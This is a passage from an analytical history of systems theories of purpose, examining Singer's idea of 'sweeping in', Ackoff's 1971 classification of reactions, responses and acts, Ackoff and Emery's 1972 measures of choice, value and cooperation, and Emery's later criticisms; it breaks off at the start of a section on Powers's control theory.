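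### Can an observer see a choice?

An observer cannot see the cook turn one knob to both 7 and 10 at the same moment, so the observer has to watch him on many evenings and judge that the conditions were the same. Such judgements are often wrong. Churchman describes how factories test a batch of bullets by firing a sample through a standard barrel. Each shot wears the barrel, so later bullets are slower even though the procedure is the same, and testers can correct for this once they know about it. The nineteenth-century astronomer Friedrich Bessel similarly explained discrepancies between observations by differences in the observers' reaction times. Singer called bringing in a further variable in this way "sweeping in".

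The cook's choice could disappear in the same way. Perhaps he uses setting 10 whenever he gets home after seven o'clock and setting 7 otherwise. If so, an observer who records when he gets home will find that the conditions determine the means. If not, the observer can also record how hungry he is or what he had for lunch. Singer encouraged this persistence. He wanted scientists whose readings all agreed to measure more finely until the readings differed, since readings that agree cannot exclude a rival explanation that also fits them. And because some mechanical image always remains possible, observations could never rule out that something earlier had determined what the cook's hand did.

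In this theory, then, choice can only mean that the conditions the observer has listed do not determine which means the individual uses. The act may still have a sufficient cause. That need not make choice an illusion. Many arrangements of a burner's atoms have the same temperature, and the temperature is real even though a finer description would mention the atoms. But physicists agree on how to measure temperature, whereas Churchman's definition doesn't specify which conditions an observer should list. The cook had a choice of setting if the observer's list omits the time he got home, but not if it includes that time.

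Variety is also not enough to establish choice. A faulty timer that turned the knob at random between 7 and 10 would show as much variety as the cook. An observer could tell them apart by disconnecting the burner. The cook would move the pot to another burner, while the timer would keep turning the knob. The observer would then have good evidence that the cook's alternatives serve a purpose, without having to ask him.

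An engineer could also build a machine that tries the next burner whenever one stays cold. Someone who recorded only the pot, the water and the four burners would see the machine use different means under the same conditions. The engineer, who also records which burners are working, would see that the machine had only one possible action each time.

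## 1971 to 1972: Ackoff and Emery on reactions, responses and acts

Whether a machine that tries one burner after another has a choice depends on which conditions an observer records. Ackoff met the same difficulty in 1971 when he tried to classify all systems, including compasses and corporations, by what they choose for themselves. He based the classification on the difference between causes that are sufficient for a change and causes that are only necessary for it. In 1972 he and Fred Emery, an Australian psychologist, published a book on a theory of purpose that took a similar approach.

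### Purpose without introspection

Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, recount that Ackoff trained as an architect before Churchman drew him into philosophy, and later advised a large brewing company for more than thirty years. Emery had worked at the Tavistock Institute in London, which studied groups and workplaces. In 1969 Emery warned systems theorists against settling on a common vocabulary too early. Ackoff quoted this warning at the start of his 1971 article but went ahead anyway because he wanted a framework to teach his students.

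Ackoff and Emery, in *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), called their approach an objective teleology. They treated purposes as properties of behaviour that other people can observe and measure, whereas a subjective teleology treats them as inner states that each of us knows by introspection and other people have to guess at. Starting from the concepts of mechanics, they derived function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness, in that order. Lewis (2002), in *Systems Thinking About Purpose*, compares their method with that of Rosenblueth and Wiener, who had argued in 1950 that purpose has a place in science only if an observer can recognise it from the act itself. The 1943 essay had been less strict, since it based the concept of purpose on people's awareness of their own voluntary activity.

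Simon quotes Ackoff and Emery's complaint that the lack of recent debate on the subject looked like "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions".

A 1999 essay by Ackoff, reprinted by Ramage and Shipp, illustrates the use of an objective teleology. He claimed that most large social systems pursue objectives other than those they proclaim. In his view, the principal function of most corporations is to give their managers a good standard of living and a good working life, and paying shareholders is only a condition of staying in business. Anyone who relied on the directors' own account would probably not reach this conclusion. But the managers' comfort might also be a regular by-product, as the thump is of a heartbeat. Ackoff's claim would have better support if managers often turned down takeovers that would have paid the shareholders well but put the managers out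 of work.

Lewis thinks that an outsider's view leaves out what matters most about human purposes. She holds that only people have purposes of their own, because only people can reflect on their actions, and she notes that courts punish a premeditated killing more severely than an unintended one. State of mind does matter in law, but a court often has to establish it from what the accused did, such as buying a weapon the week before. Ackoff and Emery wanted to use this kind of evidence.

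### Switches, lamps and programs

Ackoff's 1971 article distinguishes three kinds of change in a system. He called a change a reaction if some other event, in the system or its environment, is sufficient for it. If moving a switch is sufficient to start a motor, the motor's starting is a reaction to the switch being moved. The other event need not be necessary. A drug may be sufficient to send someone to sleep even if she could have fallen asleep without it.

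A response is a change for which some other event is necessary but not sufficient. That event is a producer of the change, in the sense Ackoff took from Singer, and the system is a co-producer. Ackoff's example is a person who turns on a light when it gets dark. The darkness does not make her press the switch, but pressing it does make the lamp light.

An act is a change for which no change in the environment is either necessary or sufficient. Ackoff thought much human behaviour consists of acts, but he also counted the changes a computer makes to its own state or its environment because of its program. For example, a computer may copy its files at two o'clock every night without any signal from outside.

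| | If the other event does not happen | If the other event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The change may or may not follow | The change always follows |
| Response | The change never follows | The change sometimes follows |
| Act | For any outside event, the change may still occur | For any outside event, the change may fail to occur |

Ackoff's "self-determined" acts still have causes, since he wrote that changes in the system's elements are both necessary and sufficient for an act. His classes therefore overlap, because a reaction can also have its sufficient cause inside the system. When the computer's clock reaches two, that internal change is sufficient for the copying, so the copying is both a reaction and an act. Ackoff evidently meant to separate changes that start outside a system from changes that start inside it, but his definition of a reaction does not do so.

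Whether an event counts as an act also depends on the period under study. An alarm clock that rings at seven seems to be acting if the observer starts watching at midnight, but not if the observer started at ten the evening before and saw somebody set it.

### Is darkness necessary?

People turn on lights in daylight to look into cupboards, test bulbs or signal to a neighbour, and they sometimes sit in the dark. Darkness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for turning on a light, so on this reading Ackoff's main example of a response is not a response to darkness. Berrisford (2017), in *Ackoff's ideas*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He suggests that a person compares the light she has with the light she needs, and that the trigger may be the moment when her need exceeds what the room provides. If she puts down a newspaper and picks up some very small print,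 she may turn on the lamp although the daylight has not changed, and doing so would be an act.

Ackoff had an answer, because he defined a producer as necessary *in a given environment and period*. Suppose a woman is reading in her sitting room and has no other use for the lamp. If it had stayed light that evening, she would have left the lamp off, so darkness was necessary. The trouble is that an observer who specifies the circumstances closely enough to make darkness necessary may, by adding a little more, also make it sufficient:

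| What the observer holds fixed | Darkness necessary? | Darkness sufficient? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | No | No | An act, if no other outside change is necessary or sufficient |
| She is reading and has no other use for the lamp | Yes | No, because she may light a candle or stop reading | Response |
| She also has no candles, wants to finish the chapter and always turns on the lamp in such cases | Yes | Yes | Reaction |

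The woman and the lamp are the same in every row, but her movement counts as a response only when it is described in neither too much nor too little detail. Ackoff gave no rule for choosing the right level of detail.

The 1971 definitions of reaction and response do not mention intention, and calling reactions unintentional and responses intentional would change what they cover. Exposure to the virus is necessary for catching measles but not sufficient, because some people are immune. By Ackoff's definition, then, a child who catches measles is responding to the exposure, although she did not intend to. A sentry may intend every one of his salutes, but if an officer's arrival is sufficient to produce them, each salute is a reaction.

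Requiring intention would exclude the measles, but it might also exclude some of the simple machines that Ackoff said could respond. A response requires only a choice of means, so a machine that can pursue only one outcome could still respond. But Ackoff and Emery treated intention as something to measure from the outcomes a system chooses, and such a machine has no choice of outcomes.

### Ackoff's ladder of systems

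Ackoff arranged systems by asking whether each one chooses its means, its ends, both or neither.

| Type of system | Means | End | Ackoff's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Vary, but the triggering event determines them | Fixed | Compass, thermostatic heating, regulated generator |
| Goal-seeking | Vary, and the system chooses them | Fixed | Maze-solving electronic rat, automatic pilot |
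| Multi-goal-seeking, including purposive in Ackoff's sense | Vary, and the system chooses them | Varies, but the initial state determines it | Computer that plays several games |
| Purposeful | Vary, and the system chooses them | Varies, and the system chooses it | Human being |

A state-maintaining system can react in only one way to any given event, but it reacts differently to different events, and all these reactions lead to the same state. Because the system can produce that state in different ways under different conditions, Ackoff said that it has the *function* of maintaining the state, but he did not say that it has a goal.

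The marble in its bowl presumably belongs on this rung as well. Nagel had to exclude it from his class of goal-directed systems, but Ackoff could include it without much harm, because the lowest rung implies neither a goal nor a choice. He would still have to accept that the marble has the function of resting at the bottom of the bowl, which sounds odd.

A goal-seeking system can respond differently to the same event, in an unchanging environment, until it produces a particular state. When the electronic rat runs into a wall, it turns right. If a second wall stops it, it goes the opposite way, and if a third does, it goes back the way it came. If it has a memory, it can go straight to the exit the next time. Ackoff held that only systems at this level or higher can learn. He defined learning as becoming more efficient at pursuing a goal while conditions stay the same, and a system with only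 one possible reaction to each event cannot improve on that reaction. Perry had made a similar distinction when he refused to say that self-regulating devices act for the sake of a result.

Thermostats can still adapt, in Ackoff's terms, because they make up for changes that reduce their efficiency. People can adapt in more ways. Someone working in a hot room may turn on the air conditioning or move to a cooler room. Someone shivering with a cold may turn up the heating or take medicine for the chills. Ackoff counted these as four types of adaptation, which differ in whether the problem came from a change in the person or in the surroundings, and in which of the two changed to deal with it.

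A multi-goal-seeking system pursues different goals from different starting states. Ackoff called such a system purposive if its goals have a common property, a much narrower sense of the word than the general one in "purposive behaviour". His example is a computer that can play draughts as well as noughts and crosses. It chooses its moves, but an instruction from outside usually determines which game it plays. Its goals in the two games have winning in common, so winning is its purpose.

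A purposeful system chooses its ends as well. In the 1972 definition, which Lewis quotes, it "can change its goals in constant environmental conditions" and so "displays will". Such a change of goals is hard to distinguish from a fault. A computer that sometimes played draughts when its user had asked for noughts and crosses would come closer to Ackoff's definition of a purposeful system, but its user would probably think it was faulty.

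Ideal-seeking systems are a subclass of purposeful ones. Ackoff distinguished goals, which a purposeful system can reach within a given period, from objectives, which take longer. A pupil's goal may be to pass this year's examinations and her objective to graduate. An ideal is an objective that people can approach without limit but never reach, such as error-free observation. After reaching a goal or objective, an ideal-seeking system sets itself another that is closer to the ideal. Singer's scientists, who measure more finely whenever their readings agree, would be an example.

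Engineers still use some of these terms. In SEBoK, a reference work on systems engineering, *Purposive (glossary)* classes most machines and software as purposive in Ackoff's sense, along with people who perform set tasks on demand. SEBoK's entry on "purposeful" covers ["sufficiently complex machines"] as well as people, but Ackoff's definition doesn't require complexity, only that a system can change its ends while conditions stay the same.

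### The thermostat's promotion

The thermostat's low position is surprising because Rosenblueth and colleagues had used negative feedback to define teleological behaviour. Many cyberneticians agreed with them. In a definition reproduced on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff lists maintaining a steady state among the things that teleology studies in cybernetics. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) thought psychologists had blundered by dismissing control theory as a mere analogy with machines.

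Both positions are defensible because they address different questions. In a theory based on feedback, the question is whether a system acts to reduce an error. Ackoff asked whether it could have acted otherwise in the same conditions. A thermostat reduces errors well but has no alternatives, whereas a person choosing between two equally good routes home does, whether or not feedback explains the choice.

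But Ackoff did not apply his own question consistently. He classed automatic pilots as goal-seeking, which ranked them above thermostats. A simple autopilot that always applies 5 degrees of rudder when the ship is 10 degrees off course can react in only one way to that error, so it ought to rank with the thermostat.

Berrisford quotes a 1999 passage in which Ackoff moved the thermostat to a higher level and called both systems goal-seeking, because somebody has programmed a desired outcome into them and they do not choose it. This is more consistent, but it drops the criterion that separated the two lowest levels in 1971, which was whether a system has a choice of means.

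Ackoff also reclassified other systems. In 1971 he had credited a game-playing computer with choosing its means. His 1999 classification, as Berrisford reports it, puts computers, clocks and plants among deterministic systems and treats animals as purposeful. By 2003 he had moved ants and fish to the systems without choice, while gibbons and humans still had it. He may have had good reasons for these changes, but an observer could not work out from the definitions alone what a fish would have to do to count as having choice.

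In the 1971 article, Ackoff first used the compass as an example of a static system, one to which no events occur, because it virtually always points to magnetic north. Later in the article he called it state-maintaining, which requires it to react to events. Both descriptions can be correct if they refer to different measurements. When someone turns the case 30 degrees clockwise, the needle settles in the same direction as before relative to the earth, so an observer who records only that settled direction finds no change. Relative to the case, however, the needle has moved 30 degrees anticlockwise.

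### What determines the rat's turn

The whole distinction between a reaction and a choice of means depends on the example of the electronic rat, so it matters whether the rat really chooses. Suppose an observer records only whether a wall has stopped the rat. After being stopped, the rat sometimes turns right, sometimes turns left and sometimes retreats. The wall seems necessary for each of these movements, since the rat keeps going straight until something stops it, but it is not sufficient for any one of them, so the movements are responses.

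Now suppose the observer also records how many times in a row a wall has stopped the rat:

| Stops in a row | What the rat does next |
|---|---|
| 1 | Turns right |
| 2 | Goes the opposite way |
| 3 | Returns in the direction from which it came |

Each line has only one outcome. The wall and the count together are sufficient for the turn, so the turn is a reaction. If the observer treats "first stop", "second stop" and "third stop" as different events, the rat also meets Ackoff's definition of a state-maintaining system, or at least comes very close. It reacts in one way to each event and differently to different events, and where it succeeds, these reactions lead to the same outcome, getting out of the maze. The rat is now classified one level lower, although its behaviour is the same.

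This is hard to see in Ackoff's definition of goal-seeking, which requires only that the *environment* stay the same. The maze stays the same while the rat tries its three directions, but something inside the rat changes each time a wall stops it. Ackoff's definition of a purposeful system, however, refers to producing an outcome in different ways "in the same (internal or external) state". If the internal state must also stay the same, the rat has no choice of means.

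Adding a memory does not help. A rat that has stored the correct path takes a different turn on its second run because its memory has changed. Someone who could read that memory would know the turn in advance.

An observer can often replace a system's internal state with a record of what has happened to the system. Someone could discover the rat's rule by opening it, but watching it hit the walls a few dozen times and counting the collisions would work nearly as well. An objective teleology could therefore take account of the rule even if it ignored what is inside a system and considered only what an outsider can see.

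Even the boundary between a system and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. In the early 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon built a maze-solving mouse that was little more than a magnet on wheels. Its memory was a set of relays under the maze floor. If the system is the mouse and the relays, its environment stays the same while it tries different directions. If the system is only the mouse, the relays are part of its environment, which changes at every wall.

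Ackoff claimed that the electronic rat's rule would eventually get it out of any maze that has a way out, but the rule as he gave it fails in some mazes. In a straight corridor closed at both ends, with an opening halfway along one side, the rat runs to one end, finds walls to the right and left, turns back and runs past the opening to the other end, where the same thing happens. It goes back and forth for ever. An observer who saw the rat only in a few well-chosen mazes might think it was trying whatever would get it out, but in the corridor it is obviously following a fixed routine.

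The objection also applies in reverse to the thermostat. At 20 degrees, halfway between its switching points, the heating may be on or off, depending on which point the room last reached. An observer who records only the present temperature will find that the thermostat does different things under the same conditions. It will appear to have a choice because the observer has left out its recent history.

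Ackoff thought a system made of simple mechanisms could choose. In one of his examples, one device closes any open windows when the room gets cold, and another lights the furnace if the room is still too cold soon after. Each device is state-maintaining, but he called the pair goal-seeking. The cold is necessary for lighting the furnace but not sufficient, since closing the windows is sometimes enough to warm the room. So for Ackoff, a choice of means could consist of trying something else when the first attempt fails. This is a useful distinction between systems, and an engineer can test for it by nailing a window open and checking whether the furnace lights. But the example conflicts with his statement that goal-seeking behaviour is not reactive, because every step the pair takes has a sufficient cause.

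### A purposeful machine with a random controller

Ackoff also explained how to build a purposeful system from parts that are not purposeful. For example, two garden robots might divide their work so that on dry days robot A pulls weeds and robot B collects slugs, and on wet days they swap tasks. Each is goal-seeking in any given weather, and the weather determines its goal. Each morning, a controller picks one robot at random to switch on, with a nonzero chance of picking either. On dry days the combined machine sometimes weeds and sometimes collects slugs, so the weather no longer determines its goal. Ackoff concluded that such a machine would choose both its ends and its means, and so would be purposeful.

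He suggested that the controller could be a computer using random numbers. Most computers produce such numbers by a fixed rule. For a very small example, start with 1, and get each new number by multiplying the last one by 7 and keeping the remainder after division by 11:

1, 7, 5, 2, 3, 10, 4, 6, 9, 8, and then 1 again.

If the controller switches on A for numbers up to 5 and B for higher numbers, it picks A, B, A, A, A, B, A, B, B, B. A neighbour who watched it on these ten mornings would find no pattern and could reasonably call the machine purposeful. The programmer knows what it will do every day until it breaks down. To her it is at most purposive in Ackoff's sense, because the stored number and the weather determine its goal.

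A controller driven by radioactive decay would avoid this, because as far as physicists know nothing determines when a particular atom will decay. But the machine would then collect slugs when the atom decayed, and there would be no reason for it to collect slugs rather than weed. Ackoff said that purposeful systems display will. Either a Geiger counter is enough to supply will, in which case will is much less than most people mean by the word, or the definition of a purposeful system has left something out.

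### Objective for whom?

The best defence of Ackoff's classes is that he meant them to be relative to a description. He wrote that a system has an unlimited number of properties, and that its state consists of the ones relevant to a particular piece of research. A house may be a system to an architect and the environment of a family to a social psychologist. Ackoff accepted that systems are objective, but also subjective in so far as the researcher's interests determine which elements form them. So the rat can respond under one description and react under another without contradiction.

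Once two observers agree on a description, they can settle the rest by experiment. They can put the rat in front of the same wall fifty times and count its turns, without having to imagine what it is like to be a rat. The approach is objective in this respect, and it improves on arguments about whether a machine "really" wants to get out.

Relative classes are also useful when the description suits somebody's practical problem. Ackoff was mainly interested in organisations, which he thought differ from organisms because their parts are purposeful. A manager can set an employee's hours, pay and instructions. If these do not determine what the employee tries to achieve, the employee is purposeful with respect to everything the manager controls. This describes the employee in relation to the manager, so it would still be true if a physiologist with perfect knowledge could predict the employee's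 every move. It also helps to explain Ackoff's observation that a committee of purposeful people may be unable to agree on anything, and so do less than any of its members could.

But this defence weakens the meaning of "objective". Many relative quantities are still objective. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the ground, and a simple rule converts one speed into the other. No such rule converts one description of choice into another. An observer who ignores the rat's count of stops and finds that it responds cannot infer from this what they would find if they included the count. They have to look again, and may find either a sufficient cause or more variety.

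Always using the more detailed description would remove the observer's discretion, but a deterministic world would then contain no choices of means or ends, and every system Ackoff placed above the lowest level would no longer qualify for its level. If the coarser description were always used, a thermostat would count as making choices, and an observer who ignored enough detail could attribute choices to almost anything.

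For the same reason, the human being's place at the top is less secure than it looks. No one has a description of a person detailed enough for most of her choices to count as reactions, so by Ackoff's definitions she is purposeful under every description observers can actually use. The garden machine would be too if nobody could find the rule behind its random numbers.

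## 1972 to 1995: Ackoff and Emery's measures of choice, and what became of them

Even if a person counts as purposeful under every description observers can use, the observers still have to find out what her purposes are and how much each matters to her. Ackoff and Emery tried to measure both in *On Purposeful Systems* (1972). According to its publisher, Routledge, the first part of the book leads to a "quantitative formulation" of personality. Their measures are based on three quantities Ackoff had used since the 1950s: how likely someone is to take each course of action, how likely each course is to produce each outcome, and how much the person values each outcome.

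### The purposeful state

The notation appears in a short article by Ackoff (1962), *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*. An individual or group *I*, in an environment *N*, can take any of several courses of action *Cᵢ*, which may lead to various outcomes *Oⱼ*. The observer has to draw up both lists so that *I* takes exactly one course and exactly one outcome follows. Then:

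- *Pᵢ* is the probability that *I* selects *Cᵢ*.
- *Eᵢⱼ*, the efficiency of *Cᵢ* for *Oⱼ*, is the probability that *Oⱼ* occurs if *I* selects *Cᵢ*.
- *Vⱼ* is the relative value of *Oⱼ* to *I*.

The probabilities of choice add up to 1, and so do the efficiencies of any one course. The values usually do too.

*I* is in a "purposeful state" if at least two courses have some probability of being selected, at least one outcome has a positive value, and two of the courses have different, nonzero efficiencies for a valued outcome. In other words, *I* wants something and has better and worse ways of pursuing it. The first condition excludes someone who always takes the best course because she knows it is the best, since her probability of selecting any other course is zero. Ackoff called the courses "potential" ones, which suggests that he wanted to include her.

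Suppose a woman travels to a nearby town by train or by bus. Each has a fast inland route and a slow coastal one, and a controller decides every morning which to use. The inland route gets her there on time. The coastal route makes her late, but the trip is pleasant. She values being on time at 0.8 and a pleasant trip at 0.2.

| | Chance of being on time | Chance of a pleasant trip | Expected value |
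|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 |

The train is better for her. The expected value of her whole state also takes account of how likely she is to choose each one:

EV = Σᵢ Σⱼ *Pᵢ Eᵢⱼ Vⱼ*.

If she takes the train on seven mornings out of ten, this comes to 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.65.

The example uses two routes to make the outcomes mutually exclusive. Most real trips can be both punctual and pleasant, or neither, and a traveller may enjoy the sea only when she isn't worried about the time. When values depend on each other like this, Ackoff combined the outcomes into complexes. Two features give four complexes and ten give 1,024, which is too many to measure by watching one traveller.

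### Measuring a value

The 1962 article does not include a method for measuring *V*. In 1971 Ackoff defined the relative value of an outcome as the probability that a purposeful system will produce it when it can have any of the outcomes with certainty. An observer could offer the woman two taxis at the same fare, one guaranteed to go inland and the other to follow the coast. If she takes the inland taxi on 40 mornings out of 50, the estimated relative value of being on time is 0.8. Ackoff and Emery wanted to measure intention from evidence of this kind. Because the routes are guaranteed, her opinion of the odds can't affect the result, provided she believes the guarantee.

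But the 0.8 can come about in different ways. She may care about both things every morning and waver between them, or she may be in a hurry on four mornings out of five and want only the view on the fifth. In the second case, if she takes the train when she is in a hurry and the bus when she isn't, she will get what she wants 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84 per cent of the time. Taking the train every day, the better choice according to the table, would lower that to 74 per cent. So the bus may be the right choice on a particular morning, even though her average values favour the train.

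A more serious problem arises if she takes the inland taxi on all 50 mornings. Her relative values are then 1 for being on time and 0 for the pleasant trip, although she may like the coast a good deal. If another taxi arrives on time once in a hundred trips and otherwise breaks down and strands her, its expected value is 0.01, while that of the guaranteed coastal trip is 0. The formula therefore ranks the unreliable taxi higher, which almost nobody would agree with. An expected value makes sense only if *V* measures how much she prefers one outcome to another, but the 1971 definition measures how reliably she prefers it.

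One way to repair this is to use gambles, as the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had done in the 1940s to define utility. The observer raises the unreliable taxi's chance of success until she is willing to give up the certain coastal trip for it. If that happens at one chance in four, and being stranded counts as 0, then being on time is worth four times as much to her as a pleasant trip, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 again. These are the right numbers for the formula, but there is no reason to expect them to match the proportion of mornings on which she picks the inland taxi.

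### Why she took the bus

One morning the woman takes the bus. If she chooses whatever has the higher expected value *by her own estimate*, there are two obvious explanations. Let *v* be the value of being on time and 1 − *v* that of a pleasant trip, and let *p* and *q* be the chances she gives the train and the bus of being on time. The train's expected value exceeds the bus's by

(*p* − *q*)(2*v* − 1).

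With the figures in the table, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. She will prefer the bus if exactly one of the brackets is negative, which means that she either values the view more than punctuality or wrongly believes that the bus is more punctual. If both are negative, she takes the train because she wants to see the sea and thinks she will see it from the train. A well-informed traveller who values punctuality more than the view would also take the train.

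Ackoff's *E* cannot represent her mistake, because it is the actual probability of an outcome and not her opinion of it. In his notation, a mistaken traveller simply has a high probability of choosing the less valuable course. An observer who wants to know whether she is mistaken has to change something:

| Change | If she wants the view | If she wants to be on time but is misinformed |
|---|---|---|
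| Show her the punctuality records | Stays with the bus | Moves to the train |
| Offer the two guaranteed taxis | Takes the coastal one | Takes the inland one |
| Announce that the bus will always go inland | Moves to the train, which sometimes follows the coast | Stays with the bus |

These trials could also refute both explanations. Suppose she stays with the bus after reading the records, takes the inland taxi, and stays with the bus when it goes inland every day. Neither column predicts this combination. She may want to be on time but feel sick on trains, in which case the observer left an outcome off the list. But the trials work only if she believes what she reads and what she wants doesn't change between trials.

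### Knowledge as successful choice

In a comment that a bookseller quotes, W. Curtiss Priest of MIT praised Ackoff and Emery's book for its "operational definitions" of terms such as knowledge and understanding. An operational definition specifies how to test whether a word applies. In a theory with only three quantities, the natural way to test knowledge is to fix what a person wants and see whether she tends to choose the more efficient option. An observer could pay the woman £50 every time she arrives punctually. If she then takes the train on 19 mornings out of 20, she evidently knows that the train is better for that purpose.

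Testing whether someone understands why a choice works requires a change in the conditions. If a landslip closes the inland railway, someone who has only learned to take the train will go on taking it, while someone who understands why it used to be punctual will switch to the bus. Until then, the two travellers could have made the same choice every morning, so their past success would not show which of them understood why the train worked.

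Ackoff's *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* (1958) treats information similarly. It defines the amount of information in a purposeful state by the probabilities of choice, and the amount in a message by how much the message changes that amount. Ackoff also used efficiencies to measure instruction and values to measure motivation. The punctuality records inform the woman if they make her more likely to take the train. A lesson in catching the right connection instructs her if it makes her trips more successful, and a poster of the coast motivates her if it makes her care more about the view.

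This definition of information doesn't depend on whether the message is true. A forged timetable that makes her certain to take the bus carries as much information as a genuine one that makes her certain to take the train. That is acceptable for a measure of influence, but it means the measure can't be used to tell what she knows. A change in her choices also doesn't show which kind of message caused it, since either the records or the poster could make her switch vehicles.

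### Values defined by choices

An observer who says that the woman takes the inland taxi because she values punctuality, and that she values punctuality because she takes the taxi, has explained nothing. The 1971 definition easily leads to this circular reasoning because it defines value as a probability of choice. Ackoff and Emery thought some circularity was acceptable. According to Routledge, their book ends by redefining, in technological terms, the structural concepts it began with, to show a "non-vicious circularity" among all scientific concepts.

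The observer can avoid a vicious circle in this case by using the traveller's values to predict a different choice. If he measures her values with the taxis, lets her use both the train and the bus for a month so that she learns the odds, and then predicts which she will take, his prediction can be wrong. If he does this with a hundred travellers, and most of those who chose the inland taxi take the train while most of those who chose the coastal taxi take the bus, the values explain something, because choices in one situation have predicted choices in another.

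The escape is only partial, because if a traveller takes the bus against the prediction, the observer can conclude that her values have changed, that she didn't learn the odds or that he left out an outcome. He can test each of these, but every new test relies on further assumptions about what she wants or believes. In the example, *v* also affects her choice between the train and the bus only through the sign of 2*v* − 1, so a traveller with a value of 0.6 for punctuality makes the same choices as one with 0.9, whatever the odds on the two vehicles. To tell them apart, the observer needs a third outcome, such as being stranded. Later theorists proved more general limits on what an observer can learn about preferences from choices.

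### Cooperation and exploitation

Ackoff used the same numbers to describe dealings between people, which his book with Emery takes up in its third part. In the 1962 article, one party's degree of cooperation with another is the change its presence makes in the other's expected value. If being together raises the woman's expected value from 0.74 to 0.84 and lowers her friend's from 0.60 to 0.55, the friend's cooperation with her is 0.10 and hers with the friend is −0.05. Ackoff called negative cooperation conflict. He called any difference between the two figures exploitation, and the party that does better the exploiter. Exploitation is "benevolent" if both gain, "malevolent" if both lose and "normal" if one gains and the other loses.

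None of this requires intent. A stranger whose umbrella happens to keep the rain off the woman is cooperating with her, and she is exploiting the stranger, benevolently if at all. The measure of exploitation also subtracts one person's values from another's, but each person's values add up to 1 whatever their needs, so a difference of 0.15 between two people has no clear meaning.

Ackoff recognised that competition combines conflict with cooperation. He adopted the suggestion that competition is conflict conducted by rules, as in a prize fight but not a street brawl, and asked what the rules are for. Two firms compete if their conflict benefits their customers. Two tennis players with no audience conflict over who will win, but they share a third objective, recreation, which the conflict serves. An observer who recorded only the score would miss this shared objective. A good test would be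 to offer one player an immediate win by default, because a player who wanted only to win would accept.

### Philosophers and a failed sequel

The philosopher Thomas W. Simon, of the University of Florida, called the book provocative in his 1976 paper *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*. He also reviewed it for the journal *Philosophy of Science* (*Russell L. Ackoff and Fred E. Emery On purposeful systems*, 1976). In the paper, Simon observed that most philosophers who dealt with teleological terms had tried to replace them with non-teleological ones, with Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions. Ackoff and Emery are closer to the majority, since they derived purposefulness from mechanical concepts. Their complaint that nobody was debating the subject was out of date by 1977, when Nagel was answering Woodfield. But measures of efficiency and value could not settle that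 debate, because it was about which systems have goals at all.

Intersystems Publications published an edition of Ackoff and Emery's book in 1981, and Brent Ruben of Rutgers University wrote an introduction for a reprint in 2006.

Ackoff and Emery's ideas diverged over time. *Behind the Scenes*, a web page presenting Emery's papers on the site Social Science That Actually Works, describes their book as an "uneasy aggregate" of their ideas. From mid-1982 to 1984 Emery worked in Ackoff's programme at the Wharton School in Philadelphia, where they hoped to write a sequel. Each drafted a proposal, and Ackoff seems to have already written much of such a book, but after two years their views were further apart than when they started. This account comes from Emery's side, and his wife and collaborator, Merrelyn Emery, wrote much of the site's commentary.

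Ackoff and Emery also disagreed about practice. Ackoff criticised search conferences, meetings at which the members of an organisation or community plan its future together, and preferred a five-phase method of planning by design. Emery replied in 1983, in a piece included in Social Science That Actually Works' *Perspectives on Science and Other Theories*, that search conferences had worked through the same phases since 1959. He had also argued in 1976 that operational research, Ackoff's own field, was "painting itself into a corner".

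Ackoff and Emery also had different philosophical backgrounds. Ing and Metcalf trace Ackoff's thought to Singer's version of pragmatism, and Emery's to Gestalt psychology, the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Andras Angyal, and the philosopher Stephen Pepper. Emery adopted Pepper's contextualism, which starts with events in their settings rather than with separate things that are later related to each other.

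### Emery's scaffolding

In a 1995 note, two years before he died, Emery called the book "scaffolding" and rejected its definition of a system. He added that Ackoff had wanted to formalise it further. That wish is compatible with Ackoff's 1978 remark, quoted by Ing and Metcalf, that philosophy and science together can assure us only of adequate solutions to problems, and that exciting ones take art. Someone can want a more exact theory of purpose without expecting it to produce good plans.

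Ackoff's 1971 article defines a system as a set of at least two elements in which each is connected to every other, directly or indirectly, and no subset is unrelated to the rest. By this definition, a table is a system, since its legs, top, screws and glue are all connected. The definition does not mention an environment, and Ackoff allowed for closed systems that have none.

Emery wanted to describe a system and its environment together. In a well-known 1965 paper, he and the psychologist Eric Trist distinguished four kinds of connection: those within an organisation, those from the organisation to its environment, those from the environment to the organisation, and those between parts of the environment. The last kind affects the traveller if the railway buys the bus company and closes the coastal road service, because a deal between two other parties then changes her choices. Her own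 choices can also change her environment, since a railway that loses enough passengers will run fewer trains. Ackoff's notation can record new efficiencies after each change, but with *N* held fixed it doesn't describe how the changes happen.

This helps to explain Emery's interest in Sommerhoff, whose work he reprinted in a 1969 collection. Sommerhoff's directive correlation defines adaptation by a match between what a system does and what happens around it, so it cannot be stated for a system on its own. Merrelyn Emery, in a chapter on her husband's work, contrasts his reliance on "material universals" with theories built on abstract universals. Ackoff's purposeful state is abstract in roughly this sense, because any person, firm or machine is in one if its numbers satisfy the three conditions, regardless of what it is made of or how it came to be in that state.

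Emery's criticism is strongest for organisations that plan years ahead, because their competitors, customers and laws will all change in that time, partly in response to the plan. It matters less for the woman on the bus. The railway and the roads will hardly change in one morning, and we could not tell from a full account of how they affect each other whether she wanted to be on time or to see the sea.

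## 1973 to 1978: Powers's test for a purpose by disturbing the system

While Ackoff and Emery looked for a person's purposes in her choices between courses of action, the control theorist William Powers looked for them in what a system prevents from changing. If someone pushes on a thing that a system is keeping steady, the system pushes back, even if it never has a choice of what to do. Powers, Clark and McFarland had already suggested this test for purposes in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960). Powers set it out formally in a 1973 article in *Science*, which he reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989). In 1978 he published six experiments based on the same theory.

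### Control of input

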